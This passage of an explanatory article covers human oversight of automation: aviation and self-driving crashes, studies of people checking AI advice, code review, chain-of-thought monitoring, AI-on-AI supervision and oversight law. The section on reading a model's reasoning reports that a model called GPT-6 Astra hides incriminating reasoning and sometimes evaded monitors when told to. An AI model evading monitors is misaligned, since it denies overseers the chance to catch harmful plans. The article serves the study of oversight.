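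After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines how to recognise the failure and instructed pilots to leave the cutout switches off. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the tail was holding the nose down. They had to keep pulling on the controls and couldn't move the tail by hand. According to the NTSB, the flight recorder suggests that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The crew noticed the problem and knew the remedy, but the remedy worked only if they could also correct the tail's position.

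### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

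| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
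| About 1.0 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road.

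When the software finally predicted a collision, she was about 22 metres away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car needed nearly 27 metres to stop (v²/2a), even if the brakes reached that limit instantly. Uber had added the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the operator to respond in an emergency.

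An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who saw Herzberg at that point, reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked as hard as the road allowed would have stopped in about 52 metres. The NTSB also concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards her phone, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. But they also called this a typical effect of "automation complacency" and blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Less than five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according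 to Fortune (2019).

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes since the operator last took over, less than the half-hour limit Bainbridge cited. People can evidently stop paying attention much sooner than that, especially when they have a phone to look at.

### People checking automated advice

A driver has seconds to intervene, whereas a doctor or civil servant checking a computer's recommendation usually has longer. Even then, checking doesn't always help. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

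People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

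A short calculation shows why good systems are hard to improve by checking. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, f the share of those errors that a person corrects, and s the share of right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

ef − (1 − e)s

If an AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a person who corrects half of its errors but spoils 3 per cent of its right answers makes the results slightly worse. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 per cent, a person who still corrects half of its errors will make the results worse by spoiling more than about one right answer in 200.

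People also tend to accept wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group gave the right assessment about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82 per cent when the suggestion was right to 46 per cent when it was wrong.

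An encouraging case from outside the laboratory also comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated score estimating the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), reports that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had information from the call that the computer lacked, which probably helped them recognise mistakes.

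A large Swedish trial of breast screening used AI to decide which scans needed two radiologists and which needed only one. Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings than in the usual system, where two of them read every scan. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. But it shows that people can sometimes get better results while spending less time checking, if the system directs their attention well.

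### Reviewing code faster than people can read it

Programmers have long checked one another's changes before adding them to a shared program. AI now writes many of those changes, and the number of reviewers has not kept up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, ten months later, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many changes as before.

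The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

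The total amount of human review increased, even though the share of changes with written comments from a person fell. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now made about 310. The number with written comments from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and a misunderstood requirement may take months to show up. The company also gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

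The problem seems to be the volume of code more than its origin. At this company, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. But the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

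Familiarity with a program may also affect how well people oversee it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these changes, those by people who did not own the code got less scrutiny than those by core members, while the reverse was true of changes people made without AI.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, gives supervisors a chance to notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. Other AI models do most of this monitoring because there is far too much text for people to read. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called the method valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports, and a year later there are signs that it is weakening.

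OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The model's more detailed safety document, quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

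OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning more inclined to respect limits and stay within its authority. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

flags per task = rate of misbehaviour × chance of detection

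The number of flags could have halved because misbehaviour halved or because the chance of detecting it did, and the flags alone can't show which. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, and monitors can also check what a model does with its tools, so some of the reduction in misbehaviour is probably real, though it is hard to say how much.

Outside researchers were more worried about later models. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before writing the next word. Several experts feared that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Bainbridge had similarly argued in 1983 that if people had to check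 a plant computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

### Using AI to supervise AI

If people can't read everything an AI produces, a second AI can read it and tell them where to look. Finding one mistake in 1,000 lines of code may take hours, but checking one that the second AI has pointed out may take a minute. People only have to check what it reports, as they would check a proof found by an AI they don't trust. However, they won't see any mistakes that the second AI misses.

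OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with a model trained to criticise code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model improved on its results by reporting fewer nonexistent problems while finding about as many bugs.

Another approach is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person who knows less than either decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about stories that the models could read but the judges couldn't. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. But each question had a right answer, and one of the models always argued for it. In a debate about what a hospital's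 record system should do, there might be no right answer for either model to defend.

Oversight becomes harder as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games. When the system would normally win about ten of eleven contests against its supervisor, the paper estimated that the supervisor would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only 10 per cent of the time at finding a flaw hidden in code. Games are a rough guide to real supervision, but these results give little reason to expect a weaker AI to reliably supervise a much stronger one.

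Automatic monitoring also has to avoid raising more false alarms than people can check properly. Suppose an AI takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,089 alarms, of which only 90 are real, and people are bad at watching for a problem that appears about once in every 112 alarms. If the monitor flags only one harmless action in 10,000, it raises about 190 alarms, nearly half of them real, and people can give each one proper attention.

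OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra in which the model operates tools, inside the company and among its customers. Its overview gives no figures for how often the monitors raise false alarms or how much the people who read the alarms catch. OpenAI says Astra's results show a need for ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

### When the law requires a person

Governments often respond to these risks by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. When something goes wrong, the human overseer may also take the blame for decisions made by the agency and the supplier.

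Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before the agency could adopt the system. Green did not conclude that people should be left out of decisions.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is one of the most detailed requirements for human oversight so far. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for problems, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on automated advice. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features,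 two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that, according to The National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

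Article 14 covers nearly everything that human oversight needs, and its warning about excessive reliance shows that its drafters knew the research. But it sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch. Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect someone from it, and two people given the same misleading information may make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Green's proposal would require an agency to test its reviewers before relying on them. The agency could mix known errors into their ordinary work and count how many they caught under their usual workload, time limits and alarms.
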